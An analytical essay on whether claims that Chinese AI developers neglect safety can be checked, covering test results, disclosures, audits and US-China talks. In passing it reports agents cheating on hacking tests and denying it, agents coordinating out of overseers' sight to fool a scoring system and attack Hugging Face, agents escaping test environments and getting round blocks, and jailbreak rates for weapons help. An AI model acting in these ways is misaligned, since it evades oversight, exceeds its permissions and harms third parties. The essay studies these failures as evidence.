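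The open-weight models included Chinese ones from Z.ai and Moonshot and an American one from Nvidia. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) ("OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors") reports that these models were among the worst cheaters, but that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated even more. On this test, the Chinese models did much worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models but better than those two American models.

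The order changes when Gray Swan tests agent hijacking. East Money, a Chinese financial news site, reports in *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) ("AI cheating-rate results released") that a series of 15 attacks hijacked Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7% of the time, and one of Google's Gemini 4 models 2.3% of the time. Google makes both the model that cheated most and one of the hardest models to hijack. Open-weight models did much worse than closed ones, and the worst result came from an American company, Nvidia. Most of the Chinese models in these comparisons are open and most of the American ones are closed, which suggests that openness explains part of the apparent difference between the two countries.

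Gray Swan also measures how often an attacker gets help with chemical or biological weapons. For chemical weapons, a single attempt succeeds 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. Neon's rate is about four times Astra's, but the ratio shrinks when an attacker keeps trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker who tried fifty times would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 95% chance against Neon. Real attempts are not independent, and a company may notice and ban someone who keeps trying. Even so, the safeguards that do best on a single attempt may not stop a persistent attacker.

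Small differences in the cheating rates mean little. Gray Swan ran 25 scenarios, and Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% has an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%, which almost reaches Gemini 4 Neon's result. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a reason to keep them happy, although it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It is developing more tests with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model came last on hijacking, so the partnership did not obviously help the model's score.

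### What developers publish about their precautions

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used AI agents, up to the end of 2025. It found safety frameworks for half of the agents, but for only one of the five Chinese agents, Z.ai's. That leaves 14 of the 25 agents from other countries with a framework.

This difference could be due to chance, because it rests on only five agents. Five agents picked at random from the 30 would have about a one-in-six chance of including no more than one with a framework. Staufer and colleagues also warn that the Chinese developers may comply without documenting it publicly. They asked two native Chinese speakers to check for frameworks published only in Mandarin, so they probably missed few public documents, but they would not have found internal rules that a company never published.

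Most developers outside China were not very open either. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and found nothing public in 135 of 240 cases. The developers of 25 of the 30 agents had disclosed no results from their own safety tests. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with all eight kinds. Moonshot's agent and Manus, from a company registered in the Cayman Islands, had one kind each.

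Individual releases show a similar contrast. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, it published scores for coding but, according to CAISI, none for hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers dangerous biological, chemical and hacking capabilities, the model's ability to improve AI, and OpenAI's use of the model inside the company. Outsiders can assess OpenAI's tests because the company described them, but they can't assess any similar tests Z.ai may have run.

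The law explains part of this difference. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that since January 2026 California has required large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must instead register their models with the government and pass a security assessment before release. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. China is stricter in this respect, but its assessments mainly cover matters such as political content, discrimination and reliability, not catastrophic risks.

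Chinese institutions have also started to address catastrophic risks. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a template framework for developers that covers hacking, biological threats and loss of control. It sets "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can lead a developer to stop work on a model or not release it. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments in December 2024 to test their models before release, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. As with Western companies' promises, signing does not show that a company carried out the tests.

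DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or hack, but it did not disclose the results. If the report is right, this is an example of the undocumented practice that Staufer and colleagues warned about. It would not show that the results were reassuring or that DeepSeek acted on them.

China also has a testing program, run by CAICT, a research institute with ties to the Chinese government. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that in 2025 CAICT tested the security of 15 code-writing models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium and three as low, and put one in its safest category. A Chinese institute was therefore willing to report serious faults in Chinese models. But it kept most of the results anonymous, so outsiders could not use them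 to compare companies or avoid the riskiest models.

CAICT's 2026 round was open to companies that registered for it, so a company that expected to fail could stay away. A certificate would therefore be better evidence about the company that earned it than about the rest of the industry. ChinAI also reports the legal scholar Zhang Linghan's view that Chinese rules do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. She thinks the rules depend mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

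### Does openness make a developer look worse?

Nobody can rank developers by counting their published incidents, because developers can report only the incidents they notice and may not publish all of those. Suppose a careful company's agents seriously misbehave ten times in a year, and the company detects eight of these incidents and publishes them all. A careless company's agents misbehave thirty times, but the company detects only six incidents and publishes three. The careful company would then have more published incidents, even though its agents misbehaved less often.

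Investigating incidents can also bring bad publicity. The commentary *anthropic has some alignment problems* discusses three occasions when a Claude model started hacking outside systems during a test. It also reports that Anthropic had paused its riskiest reinforcement learning and planned to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review the incidents independently. Someone who read only the title would learn about the problem but not the planned review. A competitor that never looked for such behavior would have avoided this publicity.

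Outside tests also bring bad publicity to the companies that take part, which untested companies avoid. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a UK AISI study cheated on hacking tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. UK AISI counted an action as cheating if the model broke an explicit rule or went outside the scope of the task, and it did not prompt any model to cheat. The true rates could be higher, because the AI model UK AISI used to search the records may have missed some cases. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that the two companies' agents took unauthorized actions online during a British evaluation.

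Collections of incidents have the same problem. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and used some form of deception. METR began the collection for its *Frontier Risk Report*. An online summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), lists the participating companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four are American, so researchers had more opportunity to learn about American failures than Chinese ones.

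There is no good reason to think Chinese agents are free of the problem. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a nonprofit that has long warned about catastrophic risks from AI, includes a case from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and AI agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

Few governments make companies report incidents in a way that would allow a fair count. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a Chinese-led World Internet Conference study with contributors from several countries, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

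However, a company that discloses incidents is not necessarily careful. According to Faisal, Hugging Face disclosed the July attack by OpenAI's agents on 16 July and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later, so the public first heard about it from the victim. A company may also admit to an incident because it expects someone else to reveal it, or because admitting it helps its case for regulation. Disclosure is most informative when the company could have kept quiet and describes what went wrong in enough detail for others to prevent it.

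### What tests of products miss

Tests of a released model cannot show whether its developer protects the weights from theft, monitors the agents its staff use, or acts on early warnings. Two developers could release equally well-behaved models even if one took far greater risks inside the company.

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's test. Four months earlier, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool the scoring system of a hacking test, and they attacked Hugging Face in the process. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that OpenAI's teams had seen agents break out of test environments as early as May, two months before that incident. Testing ChatGPT could not have revealed these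 warning signs.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so OpenAI probably did not train the model on the answers. OpenAI may have fixed the underlying problem by November, or its models may behave well in short tasks but still go wrong when hundreds of them work together for days. To find out which is true, someone would need to examine OpenAI's internal records or test large groups of agents under the conditions in which OpenAI uses them.

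Even someone ranking only released models would have to decide how much weight to give each kind of test, and that depends on which danger they are concerned about. Resistance to hijacking matters more to a company that lets an agent read its email than to someone worried that a developer will lose control of an AI system before releasing it.

Test results therefore cannot provide the chances of catastrophe that the break-even condition requires. CAISI's figures of 8% and 94% are the shares of malicious requests that a few models answered in 2025. The gap is a reason to suspect that DeepSeek put less effort into safeguards, and on this evidence alone a DeepSeek lead seems somewhat more dangerous. But it does not show that a DeepSeek lead would be twelve times as dangerous.

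The most capable systems need the most careful handling, and American companies have most of them. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, the hardest the institute has built. UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so ordinary customers would not get the same help. But someone who stole the weights might, and agents working inside OpenAI have already attacked another company. While American companies keep this lead, a serious lapse inside one of their laboratories could do more damage than a weaker Chinese model that answers questions it should refuse.

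## How can a claim about a rival's safety be checked?

"They don't take safety seriously" is almost impossible to check, because someone who believes it can dismiss a good test result as luck and a published policy as public relations. A claim about a rival is easier to check, and harder to misuse, if people take it through five steps:

1. State the claim so that it could be false, naming the developer, the practice and the date.
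2. Name the comparison, and measure both sides in the same way.
3. Decide what would count against the claim before looking at the evidence.
4. Apply the same test to the speaker's own side.
5. Ask separately whether the claim, if true, is a reason to go faster.

Someone might claim that a company released its model in June without testing whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon, and that its main competitor did run such a test. The company could refute the claim about itself by producing test results dated before the release.

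People can easily start checking a claim without first deciding what would count against it. Officers who believed in hidden Soviet missiles could explain away every photograph that showed none because they had never said how many such photographs would change their minds. Checking one's own side for the same fault often changes the claim instead of refuting it. For example, if neither company has published its test results, the accuser has found a fault in the industry, which is no reason to prefer one company to the other.

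A claim that passes all these checks may still not justify acceleration, because the break-even condition also depends on how much danger moving faster would add.

### How much is a competitor's word worth?

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a developer is careless, and then a competitor accuses it of carelessness. The competitor gains from the accusation, so it might well make it even if it were false. Say it would make the accusation 90% of the time if it were true and 70% of the time if it were false. Out of 100 cases, 50 would involve a careless developer and produce 45 accusations, while the other 50 would produce 35. So 45 of the 80 accusations would be true, and hearing one should raise your estimate only from 50% to about 56%.

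Now suppose an independent laboratory tests the developer's model and gets a bad result. That result is five times as likely if the developer is careless (50%) as if it is careful (10%), so it raises the estimated probability of carelessness to about 87%. The table also covers a more sceptical starting point and a good test result. All the figures are illustrative.

| Evidence | Starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
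|---|---|---|
| The competitor's accusation | 56% | 24% |
| The accusation and a bad independent result | 87% | 62% |
| The accusation and a good independent result | 42% | 15% |

Repeating an accusation adds no evidence if everyone got it from the same source. If ten officials repeat an accusation they read in the same briefing, someone who was 50% confident that it was true should become 56% confident. Mistaking the officials for ten independent witnesses would raise that person's confidence to 93%.

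A statement that goes against the speaker's interests can be much stronger evidence. If executives would praise a competitor's precautions 10% of the time when the praise was deserved and 1% of the time when it wasn't, hearing such praise should raise a listener's confidence that it is deserved from 50% to 91%. Nobody knows the real percentages, but trying to estimate them makes a listener ask whether the speaker would have said the same thing if it were false.

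### What outsiders can see

Company documents are useful mainly because they let outsiders catch a company breaking its commitments. For example, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and describes tiers of dangerous capability. In the highest tier for hacking, a model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Outsiders can compare that description with what OpenAI's later models can do.

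Other parts of the document are too general to test. OpenAI writes that it encrypts unreleased model weights, monitors them continuously and controls who can reach them, but a reader cannot tell how often somebody gets around the controls. Its tiers for loss of control, except those for AI self-improvement, "remain exploratory." Developers also choose which of their test results to publish, and CAISI found that the results DeepSeek chose made its V4 Pro model look better than it was.

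Tests of released models don't depend on a company's honesty, but an accurate result can still give a false picture of the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe four ways this can happen:

- The company has many models, and the testers examined only the best-behaved one.
- The company later changes the settings around the model, for example by loosening a filter or adding a tool.
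- Parts that are safe separately become unsafe together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat causes harm as part of an agent that carries out a long series of steps.
- The company protects its public service well but leaves the weights exposed, and a thief can run stolen weights without the public safeguards.

Incident reports can reveal failures inside a company, but while reporting is voluntary, the most open company may look the worst. Disclosure laws reduce this problem by making careful and careless companies report the same things. Zhang and colleagues summarize the deadlines:

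| Rule | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days |

The EU code is voluntary, but developers who don't sign it must show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so developers have one less reason not to report. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a published framework there is better evidence of a developer's practices than an executive's speech.

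These laws don't help with incidents that companies fail to notice, and the reports go to governments, so a competitor or a voter may never see them.

Whistleblowers can reveal things that no product test can, such as a warning that managers ignored. The West learned the most about the Soviet biological weapons program from defectors. But an employee usually knows only part of one company, so a whistleblower's account rarely supports a comparison between companies. The number of whistleblowers also depends on how dangerous it is to speak out. Several researchers at American companies publicly criticized their employers in 2026. If employees elsewhere risk prison for doing the same, their silence is almost no evidence that their companies are careful.

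Governments can also use spies, intercepted messages and satellites, and may learn things a company would never disclose. The public usually can't examine this evidence. Listeners should treat a government's claim as the word of an interested party unless the government releases the basis for it or agencies with different interests separately reach the same conclusion.

### What auditors could find

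In a third-party audit, an outside body with more access than the public examines a developer's practices. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, which differ in how much the auditors can see and how much they have to trust the company. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors could find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and anything the company hides |
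| 2 | Months, $1 million or more | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, and basic security failures | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

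At the first level, auditors mostly use the model through an online connection and accept what the company tells them about everything else. At the second, they also interview staff, read internal records and repeat a sample of the company's own tests. At the third, they can examine any system or decision.

The level of audit required depends on the claim. A few weeks of testing might be enough to show that a model can help with a cyberattack. Auditors need the second level to find out whether a company followed its own rules before a release, and at least the third to rule out a more dangerous model hidden inside the company.

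Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and, soon, the second for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible, but thought both might be ready during 2027 if heavy investment began soon. Much of their scheme doesn't fit Chinese developers of open-weight models, because they wrote mainly about companies that keep their weights private. Several of them also work for organizations that test AI systems and could gain from demand for audits. This is a reason to examine their case for auditing closely, but less of a reason to doubt their long list of what audits can miss.

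### What happens when companies pay their own auditors

A developer that hires its own auditor can choose one that is likely to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting plants must have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

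Gujarat already had safeguards against lenient auditing. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200–300, less than the cost of taking the measurements.

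The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have this kind of audit. Half of them, chosen at random, carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the measurements.
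- In the second year, they tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy.

They also had engineers repeat measurements at some plants under the old system to find out how honest the ordinary audits were. Auditors there reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. Of the auditors' particulate readings, 73% were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

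The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution where the researchers had assigned and paid them. This suggests that the improvement came from changing auditors' incentives, not just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

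If auditors never reported a clean plant as dirty, these results imply that under the old system, a clean report was about 1.5 times as likely for a plant within the limit as for one over it. Under the new system, it was about 7 times as likely. Someone who started out 50% confident that a plant was within the limit should therefore have become 61% confident after a clean report under the old system, and 88% confident under the new one.

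Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they can't tell which mattered most, and they caution that the results may not apply to other industries. Gujarat's regulator also punished polluters, cutting off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment, so plants had good reason to clean up once auditors started reporting accurately. An accurate audit of an AI developer might change little if nobody acted on it.

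Pollution is also easier to measure than the safety of an AI developer. Engineers can take a second sample from the same chimney, but two teams may disagree about whether a company's monitoring is good enough. The nearest equivalent would be for a second team to repeat some of the first team's tests without warning. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors at their third level to be paid by someone other than the company. At the second level they would rely on weaker protections, such as waiting periods before auditors can join a company they have audited, though rules of that kind had discouraging results in Gujarat.

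### Checking between governments

Governments that agree to limit AI would have to catch each other cheating, even when the cheater has a state's resources. Brundage and colleagues designed their fourth level partly for this, and give US-China cooperation on basic safety standards as an example. Inspectors would rely heavily on chips, because training a frontier model takes a huge number of them. The chips could produce signed records of what they had been running, and inspectors could compare these records with the computing power a developer owned. If a large amount was unaccounted for, it might have gone into a secret training run.

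A government could tamper with the chips or the records, so inspectors would also take some chips apart, visit data centers at short notice and interview staff. Several teams would work separately so that corrupting one would not be enough. Insiders could earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power.

These methods would be better at showing how much AI a country was training than how carefully it was doing so. Records could show that nobody had trained a model beyond an agreed size or altered one to give it a banned ability. But they could not show that a permitted model was safe, because even an auditor who sees everything may not know the weaknesses of current methods for controlling AI. Inspectors would also have to know where the chips were. Intelligence agencies would still have to find undeclared data centers, perhaps from electricity use and chip purchases.

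Secrecy is the main obstacle. An inspector who can examine a rival's best model might steal its weights or learn how to build one like it, and a government would worry even more about inspections of its military projects. Russia never let foreigners into its military biological laboratories, even after agreeing in principle to visits. A partial solution is to run tests inside sealed computing environments, where the tester can't copy the model and the developer can't see the test questions. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tried this with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

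Each side would also need to trust the chips that produce the records. China might suspect that American chips are being used for spying, and the United States might suspect that Chinese chips produce false records. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to develop its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If China succeeds, inspectors will have to understand two kinds of hardware.

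The idea of mutual checking has some support in China. The World Internet Conference study, to which Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent contributed, found that most of the 24 countries it assessed were relatively weak in verification. It calls for countries to coordinate verification so that outsiders can check whether companies keep their safety commitments, though contributing to such a study is much easier than letting in a foreign inspector.

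### What the US-China talks provide

In 2026 the U.S. and Chinese governments began to discuss AI regularly, but they did not begin to inspect each other. After President Trump visited President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, neither government's summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The Next Web reported that Trump said AI guardrails had been on the agenda.

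Chinese and US officials held the first AI dialogue in September as part of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi then visited Washington, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The two governments did issue matching statements that they would continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). They also agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises, according to ABC News (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

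On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI.

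None of this lets either country check the other's safety practices. The country whose model has failed writes the alert and decides whether to send it. An alert would still be strong evidence of a failure, because governments rarely invent failures of their own. But months without an alert could mean that nothing had gone wrong, that nobody had noticed a failure, or that officials had decided not to report one.

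The channel could be more useful for preventing a mistake. If an American company's agents attacked a Chinese power company without being asked, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Chinese officials might blame the US government, and a quick warning through the channel could keep them from retaliating.

If American and Chinese developers shared test methods and ran the same tests, people could also compare their results more directly and fairly. Each side would still have to trust the other's reported results, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. The two governments could share the method and keep the questions secret, but they would then need a tester they both trusted.

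### Do Chinese developers neglect safety?

Americans often claim that Chinese developers neglect safety. Amodei made a version of this claim in his September essay, and Bessent has called Chinese models "dangerous." A testable version is that, as of December 2026, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai are less likely than American frontier developers to test a model for catastrophic dangers before releasing it, and less likely to hold it back if it fails.

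A fair comparison has to include Google, Meta and xAI as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, and should compare open-weight models with other open-weight models. Evidence against the claim would include dated test results from the Chinese companies, an auditor's confirmation that the tests took place, or a release that one of the companies had delayed for safety reasons. Someone who would still make the claim after seeing all three isn't basing it on evidence.

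Chinese authorities have acknowledged catastrophic risks from AI. Zhang and colleagues report that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security beside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In an official framework updated that September, the authorities warn of weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. But the framework is not binding, and the detailed technical standard for generative AI covers 31 other kinds of risk, such as discrimination. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require developers to test for catastrophic risks and adopt safety frameworks, which implies that China did not already require them to do so.

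The government's wishes are only indirect evidence of what companies do. The companies have published little, but their silence is weak evidence that they skip these tests. As an invented example, suppose 95% of developers that skip the tests publish no results, and so do 60% of those that run them. If we initially thought there was a 50% chance that a developer skipped the tests, finding no results should raise that to only 61%. Silence from a large American developer would be more suspicious, because California's law requires disclosure.

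The claim holds up better in some forms than in others:

| Version of the claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Chinese developers publish less about catastrophic risks than OpenAI and Anthropic do | Strong |
| Their open-weight models resist misuse less well than the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models | Fairly strong, though results vary by model and test |
| Their models behave worse than all American models | Contradicted by tests of models from xAI, Google and Nvidia |
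| They test less for catastrophic dangers before release | Weak, because outsiders can see so little |
| They do nothing about safety | Contradicted by their registrations, commitments and some test results |

An American who makes the claim should face the same questions. Many American developers have also published no safety test results, OpenAI's agents have escaped its control, and American companies face no comprehensive federal AI law.

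Even if the claim is true, it may not support faster development. AsiaOne reports Bessent as saying that American laboratories must keep their technological lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, which people are using in cyberattacks. But attackers who have downloaded those models will keep them however far ahead American laboratories get. Better American models could help defenders find and repair flaws first. That is a good argument for giving defenders early access, but it supports faster development only if the extra speed helps defenders more than attackers.

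That is uncertain, because Chinese developers learn from American models, partly through distillation, so faster progress in the United States could also mean that anyone can download a model with the same hacking abilities sooner. Calling a lead the "best" defense also requires comparing it with other defenses, including the dialogue Bessent is negotiating. If the dialogue helped Chinese developers test their models properly before release, it would reduce the danger he describes without anyone having to go faster.
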